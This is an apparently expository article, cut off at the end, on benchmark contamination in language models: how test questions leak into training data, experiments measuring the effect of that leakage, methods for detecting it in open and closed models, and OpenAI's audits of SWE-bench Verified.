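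Rewording makes contamination harder to prevent. Developers often screen training data for runs of words that also occur in a test, but this can miss a paraphrase or translation. According to Singh's *LeakScale* (2026), Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that such rephrased samples evade these filters and still let a model overfit the benchmark. The risk has grown as developers train on more synthetic data, which other models write, often by reworking existing questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports near-equivalents of test questions in the public training data of the open model Olmo 3. Training on such material can also raise scores on the benchmark's other questions, which makes it hard to distinguish from developers' deliberate practice on test formats.

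Researchers can also give a company test questions by testing its models. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) documented this for OpenAI. People who tested its models through ChatGPT typed in benchmark questions, and OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on such conversations. OpenAI could therefore have trained on the questions, but this does not prove that it did.

A model that can search the web may find the answers during the test. BrowseComp, for example, tests whether a model can locate obscure facts online, so the tester cannot switch off the browser. In 2026 Anthropic investigated how its model had come across BrowseComp answers on the web. The tester has to block the pages that hold the answers or check the record of what the model read, because cleaning the training data does not remove the answers from the web.

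### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

GPQA is a multiple-choice test of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to the *Dataset Card for GPQA*, experts from other fields answer only 34% correctly, even with more than half an hour and full access to Google. The card includes a request not to post examples online, to keep them out of training data. Developers often report results on a subset called GPQA Diamond.

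In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data in detail and explains how GPQA questions got into it. Late in pretraining, the model was trained on a dataset called QA-base, which contained reworded questions from 25 standard benchmarks in English and German. These questions were all supposed to come from training splits, the parts of a benchmark that its makers set aside for training models. GPQA has no training split, but all its test questions are labelled "train", the default on the hosting site Hugging Face, and the consortium's software selected data by label. QA-base therefore included reworded GPQA questions, some from the Diamond subset, in English and in machine-translated German.

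Outsiders who examined the published dataset found the questions shortly after the release. The consortium confirmed the finding, removed GPQA from every table in its report, recalculated the averages for all 16 models and withdrew a group of held-out tests that had included GPQA. An audit found the same mistake with TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, which the consortium had not used to evaluate the model. In the original results, Soofi S led Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026).

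Members of the project argued that the incident showed the value of openness, because outsiders could not have found the mistake if the data had been private. They also pointed to an evaluation by Ellamind, which confirmed the model's results on questions withheld from training. Testing on withheld questions is a good way to address the doubt, but Ellamind belongs to the consortium, so its check was not independent.

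The consortium now chooses benchmark data from a list based on each benchmark's original publication, which would have prevented this error. It also screens its training data for word sequences that occur in its tests. The screening would be less reliable than the list at preventing a repeat, because the GPQA questions were reworded and partly translated.

The mistake was not apparent during the training run. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% during the phase that included QA-base, with no jump when the leaked questions were introduced. Scores also rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 points on MMLU's science and mathematics questions. All of QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data prepared for that phase.

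With a closed model, the same mistake would probably have stayed hidden. Outsiders would have seen only a final score that looked plausible for a model of its size, without the training data or scores from earlier stages of training. They could have looked for indirect signs of memorisation, but these are weaker when the questions have been reworded. The company might also have missed it. The Soofi team had all the data and watched the GPQA score throughout, but did not notice the problem until others pointed it out.

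### Why overlap and effect differ

No one knows how much of the 11.1-point rise came from the leaked questions. To find out, the consortium would have to train a second copy of Soofi S without those questions and compare the two models' scores.

A simple calculation shows why the number of leaked questions is a poor guide to their effect. Suppose that a share c of a test's questions was in the training data, that the model remembers the answers to a fraction m of those, and that it would have answered a fraction p of them correctly anyway. If it is equally likely to remember easy and hard questions, exposure raises its score by

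c × m × (1 − p)

If 40% of the questions leaked and a model memorized the answers to half of those, its score rises by 2 points if it would have got 90% right anyway, and by 14 points if it would have got 30% right. Searching the training data for test questions gives an estimate of c, the share of questions that leaked, but not of m, the share of those whose answers the model memorized, or p, the share it would have got right anyway.

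Developers' estimates of how much contamination raises scores vary. OpenAI found that removing questions that overlapped with the training data usually barely changed GPT-3's scores, and that the size of the change was unrelated to the amount of overlap. It concluded that either its method had flagged too much or contamination had little effect. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives similar figures for a set of medical exam questions. GPT-4 scored 73.0% on the 18.5% of questions that were in its training data and 75.1% on the rest. By contrast, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports Meta's estimate that contamination might have added up to 8 points to Llama 3's score on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

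Leaked questions may differ from the rest in difficulty, which would distort comparisons of this kind. If the leaked medical questions were harder, exposure could have helped GPT-4 even though the two scores were much the same. Widely copied questions may also be easier than average, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the effect of exposure.

Contamination estimates also depend on the overlap measure, which may count a question as leaked because of a long shared passage, a short phrase or a similar meaning. In a 2024 paper, Aaditya Singh and colleagues argued for judging these measures by whether models benefit from having seen the questions the measures flag. Their method, ConTAM, relates each question's degree of overlap to the gain in performance. If a model does no better on the flagged questions, the overlap may be real but harmless, or the measure may be flagging the wrong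 questions.

Another way to adjust a score is to treat every question the model recited as leaked and give no credit for it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls the result an Anti-Hack score. Averaged over 20 tests, ERNIE fell from 85.2% to 68.6% and from first place among the four models to last, while DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points. But the method assumes that ERNIE could not have solved any of the recited questions without having seen them. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, this lowers its score from 91.2% to 17.2%, which is surely too harsh. The runner-up's unadjusted average was 80.0%, so ERNIE would lose first place to it only if exposure accounted for more than about a third of the 16.6-point drop. The method can also be too lenient, because it misses questions that a model learned in reworded form and does not recite word for word.

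### Comparing exposed and unexposed twins

Singh designed LeakScale, published in September 2026, to measure the effect directly. He wrote 2,048 families of small programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task omits one setting, such as the threshold in a filter, and the model must choose it from four options. The correct option depends on an arbitrary pairing between a code printed in the task and a value in a private list. A model that has not seen the list can only guess, with a one-in-four chance of being right.

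For each model and kind of task, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The first adapter was trained on the pairings for half of the families, and the second on those for the other half. Each pairing appeared 64 times in training, 32 times in each of two formats. Singh then tested both adapters on every family, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain a gap between the adapter that had seen a family's pairings and the one that had not.

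He repeated the test with reworded tasks and with restructured ones, in which he renamed the database's tables and columns or the data fields. The last three columns give the gain from exposure in percentage points.

| Model and tasks | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain, original | Gain, reworded | Gain, restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
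| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All twelve gains are larger than chance would explain, but their sizes vary a good deal. The larger model gained more on SQL but less on Python. Rewording the tasks made almost no difference, and restructuring them still left gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points. The code and its correct value stayed the same in all three versions, so a model that had learned the pairing could use it whatever the rest of the task looked like.

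These figures cannot be used to correct leaderboard scores. Singh deliberately designed the tasks so that ability could not help, which left exposure more room to raise the score than it has on questions that a good model can already solve. Even so, if the models guessed whenever memory failed, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points means that they remembered only about 4% to 14% of the pairings. Singh also set the strength of the adapters and the randomness of the models' answers separately for each of the four combinations, and other settings might have produced larger or smaller gains.

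The exposure was also unusual because the adapters learned from short, direct statements of the answers after the models' main training, whereas most accidental contamination is scattered through trillions of words of pretraining text. Singh trained each adapter only once, so the experiment does not show how much the gains would vary between training runs. It still shows that exposure alone can raise a score and that rewording a test does not necessarily remove the advantage.

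### How many copies it takes

Researchers have to train models from scratch to study contamination during pretraining, which restricts them to small models. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters and put up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test in the training data. The test consists of 5,000 competition problems, and a model must write out a solution to each.

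With ten or fewer copies of the test in their training data, the models scored about as badly as those with none. At around 100 copies, their scores reached the maximum. A hundred copies is a lot of text, about 140 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), or 2% of the largest model's training data.

The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell almost to zero, however many copies of the originals the models had been trained on. LeakScale's gains survived rewording because its models needed to recall only a single value, whereas Schaeffer's had to reproduce a whole solution and were too small to work one out. A large model might memorise just enough of a leaked solution to reason through the rest, but these experiments could not test this.

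A single copy did have a measurable effect, though not on accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the reference solutions, and fitted it with the equation

L = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training. E is the level that the loss would approach with unlimited computing power, and C₀ and α describe how quickly it gets there. Without contamination, E was 3.594, and with 316 copies it was 0.035. Almost all the models trained with a single copy already had a loss below 3.594. In this narrow sense, one copy was worth more than unlimited computing power, provided the curve holds far beyond the small models used to fit it. Yet their accuracy hardly moved, because a model can predict a solution better than before and still be unable to write it.

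Longer solutions are harder to recite because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorised text. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of reciting 100 tokens correctly, but only a 2% chance of reciting 400. In practice, recitation gets easier as it goes on, because the model has more preceding text to help it predict the next token. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at the token in position t is roughly E + A × t^(−α), where E and α vary by model. If E is well above zero, the model soon makes a mistake. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, errors become rare so quickly that the model has a fair chance of reciting a solution of any length.

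Scores also depend on temperature, a sampling setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of about two in models with little contamination and by a factor of up to forty in heavily contaminated ones. The same contaminated model can therefore score very high or very low depending on the settings of the test harness.

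Multiple-choice tests seem to need far fewer copies to raise scores. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions from seven such benchmarks, including MMLU, PIQA and HellaSwag, into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. A model with 350 million parameters correctly answered 44.7% of the 10,000 questions kept out of the data for comparison, 55.7% of the questions that appeared four times and 69.9% of those that appeared twelve times. Ten copies of MATH barely raised the score of Schaeffer's largest model, which was almost the same size and had a similar amount of training text for its size. The likely reason for the difference is that, on a multiple-choice question, a model only has to rate the right option above the others.

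Larger models also gained more from the same exposure. Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens. Four copies of a test question in the training data raised scores by 5 points for the smallest model, which had 124 million parameters, and by 20 points for the one with 1.6 billion.

### Forgetting during long training runs

Those gains shrink if training continues on new text. Bordt and colleagues measure training length in multiples of about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by the 2022 Chinchilla study. At twice this amount, twelve copies of a question scattered through the data gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage. At fifteen times this amount, they could no longer detect any advantage.

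They also inserted the questions in one block early in training, some of them 144 times. After further training on clean text equal to five times the Chinchilla amount, the model did no better on these questions than on new ones. The further text had to be new, because when the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the model never completely forgot the questions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also reports substantial forgetting in a later experiment with questions from the same benchmarks.

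The effect extends to somewhat larger models. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four benchmarks four times each. Its scores rose by an average of 17 points. They then continued normal training for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared. The difference from the original model was no longer significant on two of the benchmarks, and a gain of about 2 points remained on the other two.

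Models forget earlier training examples partly because of weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. Each step multiplies what the model has kept from earlier examples by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and λ is the strength of the decay. From this, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. In their experiments, models forgot faster than the formula predicts.

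Further training can also lower a contaminated model's score while improving the model. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate practice problems. Models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test got better at predicting its solutions, but those that had seen more got worse because they lost some of what they had memorised. On altered problems that none of them had seen, fine-tuning helped in 14 of 17 cases.

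Modern training runs are long enough for a model to forget a good deal of its training data. Soofi S was trained on about 27 trillion tokens, roughly 40 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for its total parameter count. If the results from small models carry over, a few copies of a test early in that run would probably have had little effect on the model's final scores.

The GPQA questions came in much later, in the last quarter of the run. By the end of that phase, the consortium had lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak, at which point the weight decay formula implies that the model forgets a hundred times more slowly. Only a short stage of training on long documents followed. Developers often save their best material, including sets of questions and answers, for this late phase of pretraining, so the model has little time to forget a leaked test that gets in with it.

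## Detecting contamination when the training data is secret

Outsiders found the GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data because the consortium had published that data. With most commercial models, they have to look for traces of exposure in the model's behaviour, and their access limits what they can measure. Anyone can read the probability of each token from a model with public weights, but many commercial services return only text.

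### Searching the training data

The usual method is to search for passages that a test question shares with the training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from both, picked three random 50-character passages from each test question, and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. This kind of search identifies the documents that leaked the test material. But it misses reworded and translated copies, and it produces false alarms, such as when a reading test quotes a Wikipedia article that is in the training data without the test's questions.

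OpenAI did not explicitly check the human-feedback data it used in GPT-4's post-training, because it thought such a small dataset was unlikely to contain any particular question. That assumption is risky. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 logic puzzles, although its developers had tried to remove test questions. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, probably because of the copies.

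The same researchers looked for reworded copies by converting test questions and training texts into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. They then used a language model to check a sample of the closest matches for equivalence. They found equivalents for 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, even though they had searched all the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data.

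Some companies describe their own searches for contamination, as Anthropic did in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, part of a set of online notes on the card, the company filters test material out of its training data but considers some leakage inevitable. For SWE-bench, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each of Mythos Preview's code changes with the official solution and estimate the probability that it was memorised. The notes on *swe bench* explain that copied code and distinctive comments counted as evidence, but similarities that any competent programmer would produce did not. *Section 6* of the notes reports that Mythos Preview kept its lead however strictly Anthropic excluded suspect answers. Anthropic left out its results on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination.

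Benchmark makers can put a canary string, a unique marker, in their files to help developers filter them out of training data. A commenter with direct knowledge of Google's Gemini models wrote under *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Google's filter targets text containing benchmark questions whether or not it has such a marker. Outsiders cannot check Google's filtering.

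### Membership tests

A membership test uses a model's token probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the text, but a model can predict common phrases well without having seen the text. Min-K% therefore averages only the lowest probabilities, for example the bottom 5%. An unseen text usually contains a few words that the model gives very low probabilities, and a memorised text should contain fewer.

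Researchers often measure such tests by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Duan and colleagues tried these tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that they did barely better than chance, according to Braun's *Excess Separability* (2026). The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) likewise concludes that under rigorous conditions they do no better than guessing on pretraining data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each text leaves a smaller trace as models and datasets grow and developers make fewer passes over the data.

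Some earlier successes at detecting training data came from flawed comparisons. If all the training texts are older than the comparison texts, a classifier can separate them by topic and style. Braun cites work by Das and colleagues, whose classifiers did well without querying the language model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that evidence of training is much stronger after fine-tuning, when a model often goes through a small dataset several times.

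An auditor can combine weak signals from all of a benchmark's questions without reaching a verdict on each one. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods on 25 models. One of them, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect questions with similar questions that the model has never seen. On samples of 2,000 documents from a well-documented training corpus, it was right in 28 of 32 cases.

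The method did worse on real benchmarks. In all three sizes of OLMo 2, it correctly detected training on GSM8K's practice questions but also falsely detected training on those of MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the practice questions differ in difficulty or style from the test questions used for comparison, and that this difference caused the false detections.

A second method generates an artificial comparison set, but a benchmark contains too little text to train a good generator. The third, CoDeC, introduced in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), measures how often a model becomes less confident about a text after seeing other examples from the same dataset. Examples usually raise confidence on an unfamiliar dataset and may lower it on a memorised one. CoDeC could roughly distinguish training sources from unseen benchmarks, but not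 the seen part of a dataset from the unseen part. Across all experiments with known answers, the three methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

### The order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid the need for comparison questions by using the order of the benchmark's own questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically find it more probable than other orders. A model that has memorised part of the file may do so. The basic test has four steps:

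1. Join the questions in their published order and compute the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions 99 times and compute the log-probability of each version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that are more probable than the published one. Suppose there are two.
4. Calculate p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03.

If the model was not exposed to the benchmark, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 100th, so it has a 3% chance of ranking in the top three. A test with 99 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.01, however strong the evidence.

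The main version of Oren and colleagues' test divides the file into groups of neighbouring questions and shuffles the questions within each group. For each group, the tester subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published order. Suppose five groups give differences of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.26, so t is 2.3 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.04. With more groups and consistent differences, the p-value can become extremely small.

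To check the order test, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included known benchmarks. The test did not detect three benchmarks that appeared once, but benchmarks that appeared ten times gave p-values below one in ten billion. The threshold for detection was around four copies. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, four copies of multiple-choice questions were enough to raise scores, so a leak could plausibly affect a score and still go undetected by the order test.

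Oren and colleagues then tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two older open models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of widespread verbatim contamination. Mistral's result on ARC-Easy, a science test, had a p-value of 0.001, which they considered borderline given how many tests they had run. By contrast, *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the order test to 7-billion-parameter models on multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in all of them except the Gemma base model.

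Such results are valid only if the benchmark's questions were in arbitrary order. On 14 of MMLU's 57 files, the test flagged models that could not have trained on MMLU, perhaps because those files were not in random order. Benchmark makers could prevent this by shuffling their questions before publication and saying so. The test would still miss questions that leaked one at a time or in a different order, and it needs token probabilities, which major providers increasingly restrict.

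### Probes that need only text

A completion probe gives the model the beginning of a test question and checks whether the model completes it word for word. OpenAI has used such probes on rivals' models. A related quiz hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Knowledge of the subject helps little, since many wrong answers would fit, so an exact match on a distinctive option is good evidence that the model has seen the question. Failing either test is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model may have learned the answer without being able to recite the question, and post-training can suppress recitation.

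Low variation in a model's answers can also suggest contamination. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question from a deliberately contaminated Llama 2. Answers to leaked questions clustered around the model's single most likely solution, while answers to other questions varied widely. A model may also answer consistently because a question is easy for it, so an auditor needs an uncontaminated model for comparison.

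### Comparing performance on matched questions

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) look for the effect of contamination instead of its source. They call a model contaminated if its score on a benchmark is much higher than its score on similar questions would predict. This definition applies whether the model saw the questions or its developer tuned it to the benchmark in some other way.

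The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so ConStat uses a group of reference models to relate scores on one set to scores on the other. In the paper's example, a model gets 60% on the new questions. Based on the reference models, a model with that score should get about 37% on the original benchmark, but this one gets 72%, an estimated inflation of 35 points. ConStat repeats the calculation on resampled questions and reference models to estimate how likely such a gap would be by chance, and here the p-value is 0.01%.

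The meaning of a drop in score on new questions depends on how they differ from the originals. If the score falls on reworded versions of the same questions, the model has probably memorised the original wording. If it falls only on newly written questions of the same kind, the model has learned the particular problems. A drop on a different benchmark for the same skill is harder to interpret because the two tests may measure somewhat different abilities.

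Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat by fine-tuning models on benchmark questions or paraphrases of them. ConStat detected 98% of the cases in which a model's gains did not carry over to new questions, compared with 71% for the best earlier method. It also detected 89% of the cases in which gains depended on the exact wording, compared with 85%. ConStat needs only scores, so it works on closed models. Its weak point is the quality of the new questions, most of which GPT-4 Turbo wrote or reworded. GSM1k uses human-written questions to make the same kind of comparison for GSM8K.

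### A black-box audit of open and commercial models

In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) adapted CoDeC's idea to services that return only text. At selected positions in a document, they asked the model for the next token twice, first with the preceding text alone and then with extracts from three similar documents added. They recorded whether the extracts corrected a wrong prediction or spoiled a right one. The extracts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11 in a patent text from one model's training data, but corrected 10 and spoiled 1 in a patent text from 2025, which the model could not have seen.

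Only about a tenth of positions change, so Lau and colleagues focused on words that also occur in the extracts. They tested 16 positions in each of 100 documents, which took at most 3,200 requests per dataset. On 11 open base models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 0.952. CoDeC, which had access to token probabilities, reached 0.961, and a completion probe reached 0.732. The unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so differences in topic or style may have made them easier to separate.

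The method did not work well on commercial models. Lau and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6, with texts from 2026 as controls. The Claude models usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. For DeepSeek and Kimi, datasets very probably in their training data scored close to the controls. MMLU scored no higher than the controls on any of the five models.

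That result does not show that these models were never exposed to MMLU. Lau and colleagues point out that a strong model predicts such text so well that extra context changes few of its predictions, which leaves little to measure. The method also depends on prefill, which lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn this feature from newer models.

### How many questions an audit needs

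A test may find nothing because there was no leak or because it had little chance of detecting one. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate that chance from three quantities: the share of the benchmark that leaked, α; the number of questions tested, m; and the efficacy of the detector, e. Efficacy is the difference between its average scores on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen ones. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the auditor needs roughly

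m = (2.486/(α × e))²

Halving the leaked share therefore quadruples the number of questions. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, efficacies of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 correspond to AUCs of about 0.76, 0.64 and 0.53. The formula then requires these numbers of questions:

| Share leaked | Efficacy 1 | Efficacy 0.5 | Efficacy 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 99 | 2,472 |
| 10% | 618 | 2,472 | 61,802 |
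| 5% | 2,472 | 9,888 | 247,208 |

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions. An auditor using a detection method with an efficacy of 0.1, typical of a method that barely beats chance, could reliably detect a leak only if it covered more than two thirds of the questions. But a leak of 10% of the questions can add 5 percentage points to the score of a model that remembers all the leaked answers and would otherwise get half the questions right.

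Shihab and colleagues prove a limit on how well any detector can work, which depends on how differently a model behaves on seen and unseen questions, as measured with the auditor's kind of access. If the best possible score has an efficacy of 0.5, no audit of 500 questions with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect a 5% leak more than about 35% of the time. The limit does not apply when exposure produces behaviour that would never occur without it, so a single long recitation of an obscure question can be enough to show contamination.

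The calculation assumes that the auditor chooses test questions independently and that exposure to some questions does not change the model's behaviour on others. The auditor must also estimate efficacy from matched sets of seen and unseen questions, which outsiders generally cannot obtain for a closed model. The formula also underestimates how many questions small audits need. It did so in all nine experiments that passed Shihab and colleagues' checks, with a median estimate of 59% of the number needed.

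### Traces that change or fade

Rewording weakens the evidence as well. Shihab and colleagues further trained a small model on data containing four copies of each leaked question, exact in one run and paraphrased in another. The model's predictions on leaked and other questions differed by 1.01 standard deviations with exact copies and 0.70 with paraphrases. By their formula, an auditor would need about twice as many questions to detect the paraphrases. When the training data included only the answers, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

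Translating leaked test questions can largely hide the leak from detection methods run in English. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four open models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and then tested them in English. Mistral's score rose from 57.7% to 69.0% and Llama's from 33.2% to 43.1%, while Gemma and Qwen made smaller gains. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, had an AUC between 0.33 and 0.44 on these questions, worse than guessing. A quiz probe found clear signs of memorisation in Llama at higher levels of exposure but mostly failed on the other models.

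Later training can also make contamination harder to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning after contaminated fine-tuning weakened the signals existing detectors use but left the scores inflated.

Leaks during reinforcement learning pose a different problem because the model learns from rewards for whole answers rather than by predicting each token. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that older methods performed close to chance on such leaks. A new detector, Self-Critique, improved the AUC by up to 30%, though the tests used simulated leaks.

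Auditors with access to the weights can also examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak et al., 2026) compares activations across the model's layers. It found that in models contaminated during reinforcement learning, small changes to the input had larger effects and the activations pointed in less varied directions. The paper's detector outperformed methods based on the model's output.

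Braun's experiments are a reason for caution about this approach. A classifier trained to separate activations for suspect and comparison questions will use any difference between the two sets, including topic and style. Braun developed a correction that worked in simulations, then applied it to real models. In one comparison, the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun included the uncertainty of the correction. The method found no contamination even in models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated, and Braun declined to draw a conclusion from it.

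### What a result means for a closed model

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 5% of a 500-question benchmark leaked and that none of it did. If an audit with a 35% chance of detecting the leak and a 5% chance of a false alarm finds nothing, the probability of a leak falls only from 50% to about 40%. A positive result would raise it to about 88%, but only if the false-alarm rate is 5%. That rate cannot be taken for granted, because LLM Dataset Inference gave false alarms for MMLU and DROP at every model size on OLMo 2.

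A negative result can rule out only the kinds and sizes of leak that the audit was likely to detect. An order test that finds nothing is good evidence that the training data did not contain many exact copies of the whole benchmark file, provided later training has not hidden them. It is weak evidence against a few copies, paraphrases or translations. A small gap in ConStat is more useful to a buyer because it suggests that the score carries over to similar questions, whatever the training data contained.

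What a positive result shows also depends on the method. A long, exact recitation or a very small p-value on a properly shuffled benchmark is strong evidence that the model saw the material, but neither shows how many points it gained. ConStat estimates how many points a score is inflated by but does not identify the cause, which could be leaked questions, practice on the format or selection among variants.

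None of these methods can establish that a company deliberately trained on a test. The leak in Soofi S was an accident, but a developer that added the same questions on purpose could have produced the same model. Many copies of a test in the training data don't prove intent either, since a popular benchmark may appear all over the web. Evidence of intent has to come from internal records, such as those showing who added a dataset, what they knew about it and whether they kept it after a warning.

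Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that a transparent record of the training data is still the most reliable basis for claims about contamination. A company could let independent auditors search its data without making it public, though the search would need to cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It could also publish its search method and its scores with and without the benchmark questions that matched the training data. To make statistical audits more reliable, it could give auditors token probabilities and matched sets of questions that it knows the model has and has not seen. If auditors found a leak, retraining without the leaked material would show its effect on the score.

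## The rise and withdrawal of two coding benchmarks

Companies seldom publish that kind of evidence, but in 2026 OpenAI published some about two coding benchmarks it had promoted. It helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on that benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation five months later. Its audits found signs of contamination and many tasks whose tests reject correct solutions.

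### How SWE-bench grades a fix

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Its tasks come from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Each task begins with an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have since resolved with a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The pull request contains the fix and some unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as intended.

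OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the grading:

1. The tester restores the project to its state before the fix and gives the model the code and the text of the issue, but not the tests.
2. The model edits the code.
3. The tester runs the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, to see whether the model has resolved the issue.
4. The tester also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to see whether the model has broken anything else.

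The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a test may require something that isn't in the issue. In one task, a user of the machine learning library scikit-learn noticed that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The developers responded by warning users that the setting did nothing and would disappear in a later version. The hidden test requires the exact wording of this warning, which the developers chose in a discussion that the model cannot see.

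OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators worked with 93 Python developers to find such problems in 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its issue was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 excluded a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the whole process removed 68.3%. OpenAI kept 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, including as many as possible that would take a programmer more than an hour.

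GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the filtered set, compared with 16% on the original. The filtered set had a larger share of quick tasks, which explains some of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as they would if the filter had removed impossible tasks. OpenAI already warned that models had probably trained on the tasks, since they came from public web pages.

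### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or programmer.

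The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. One such task requires a change to the diagrams drawn by pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The developers' fix includes a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name. The task description doesn't mention the name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check any diagrams.

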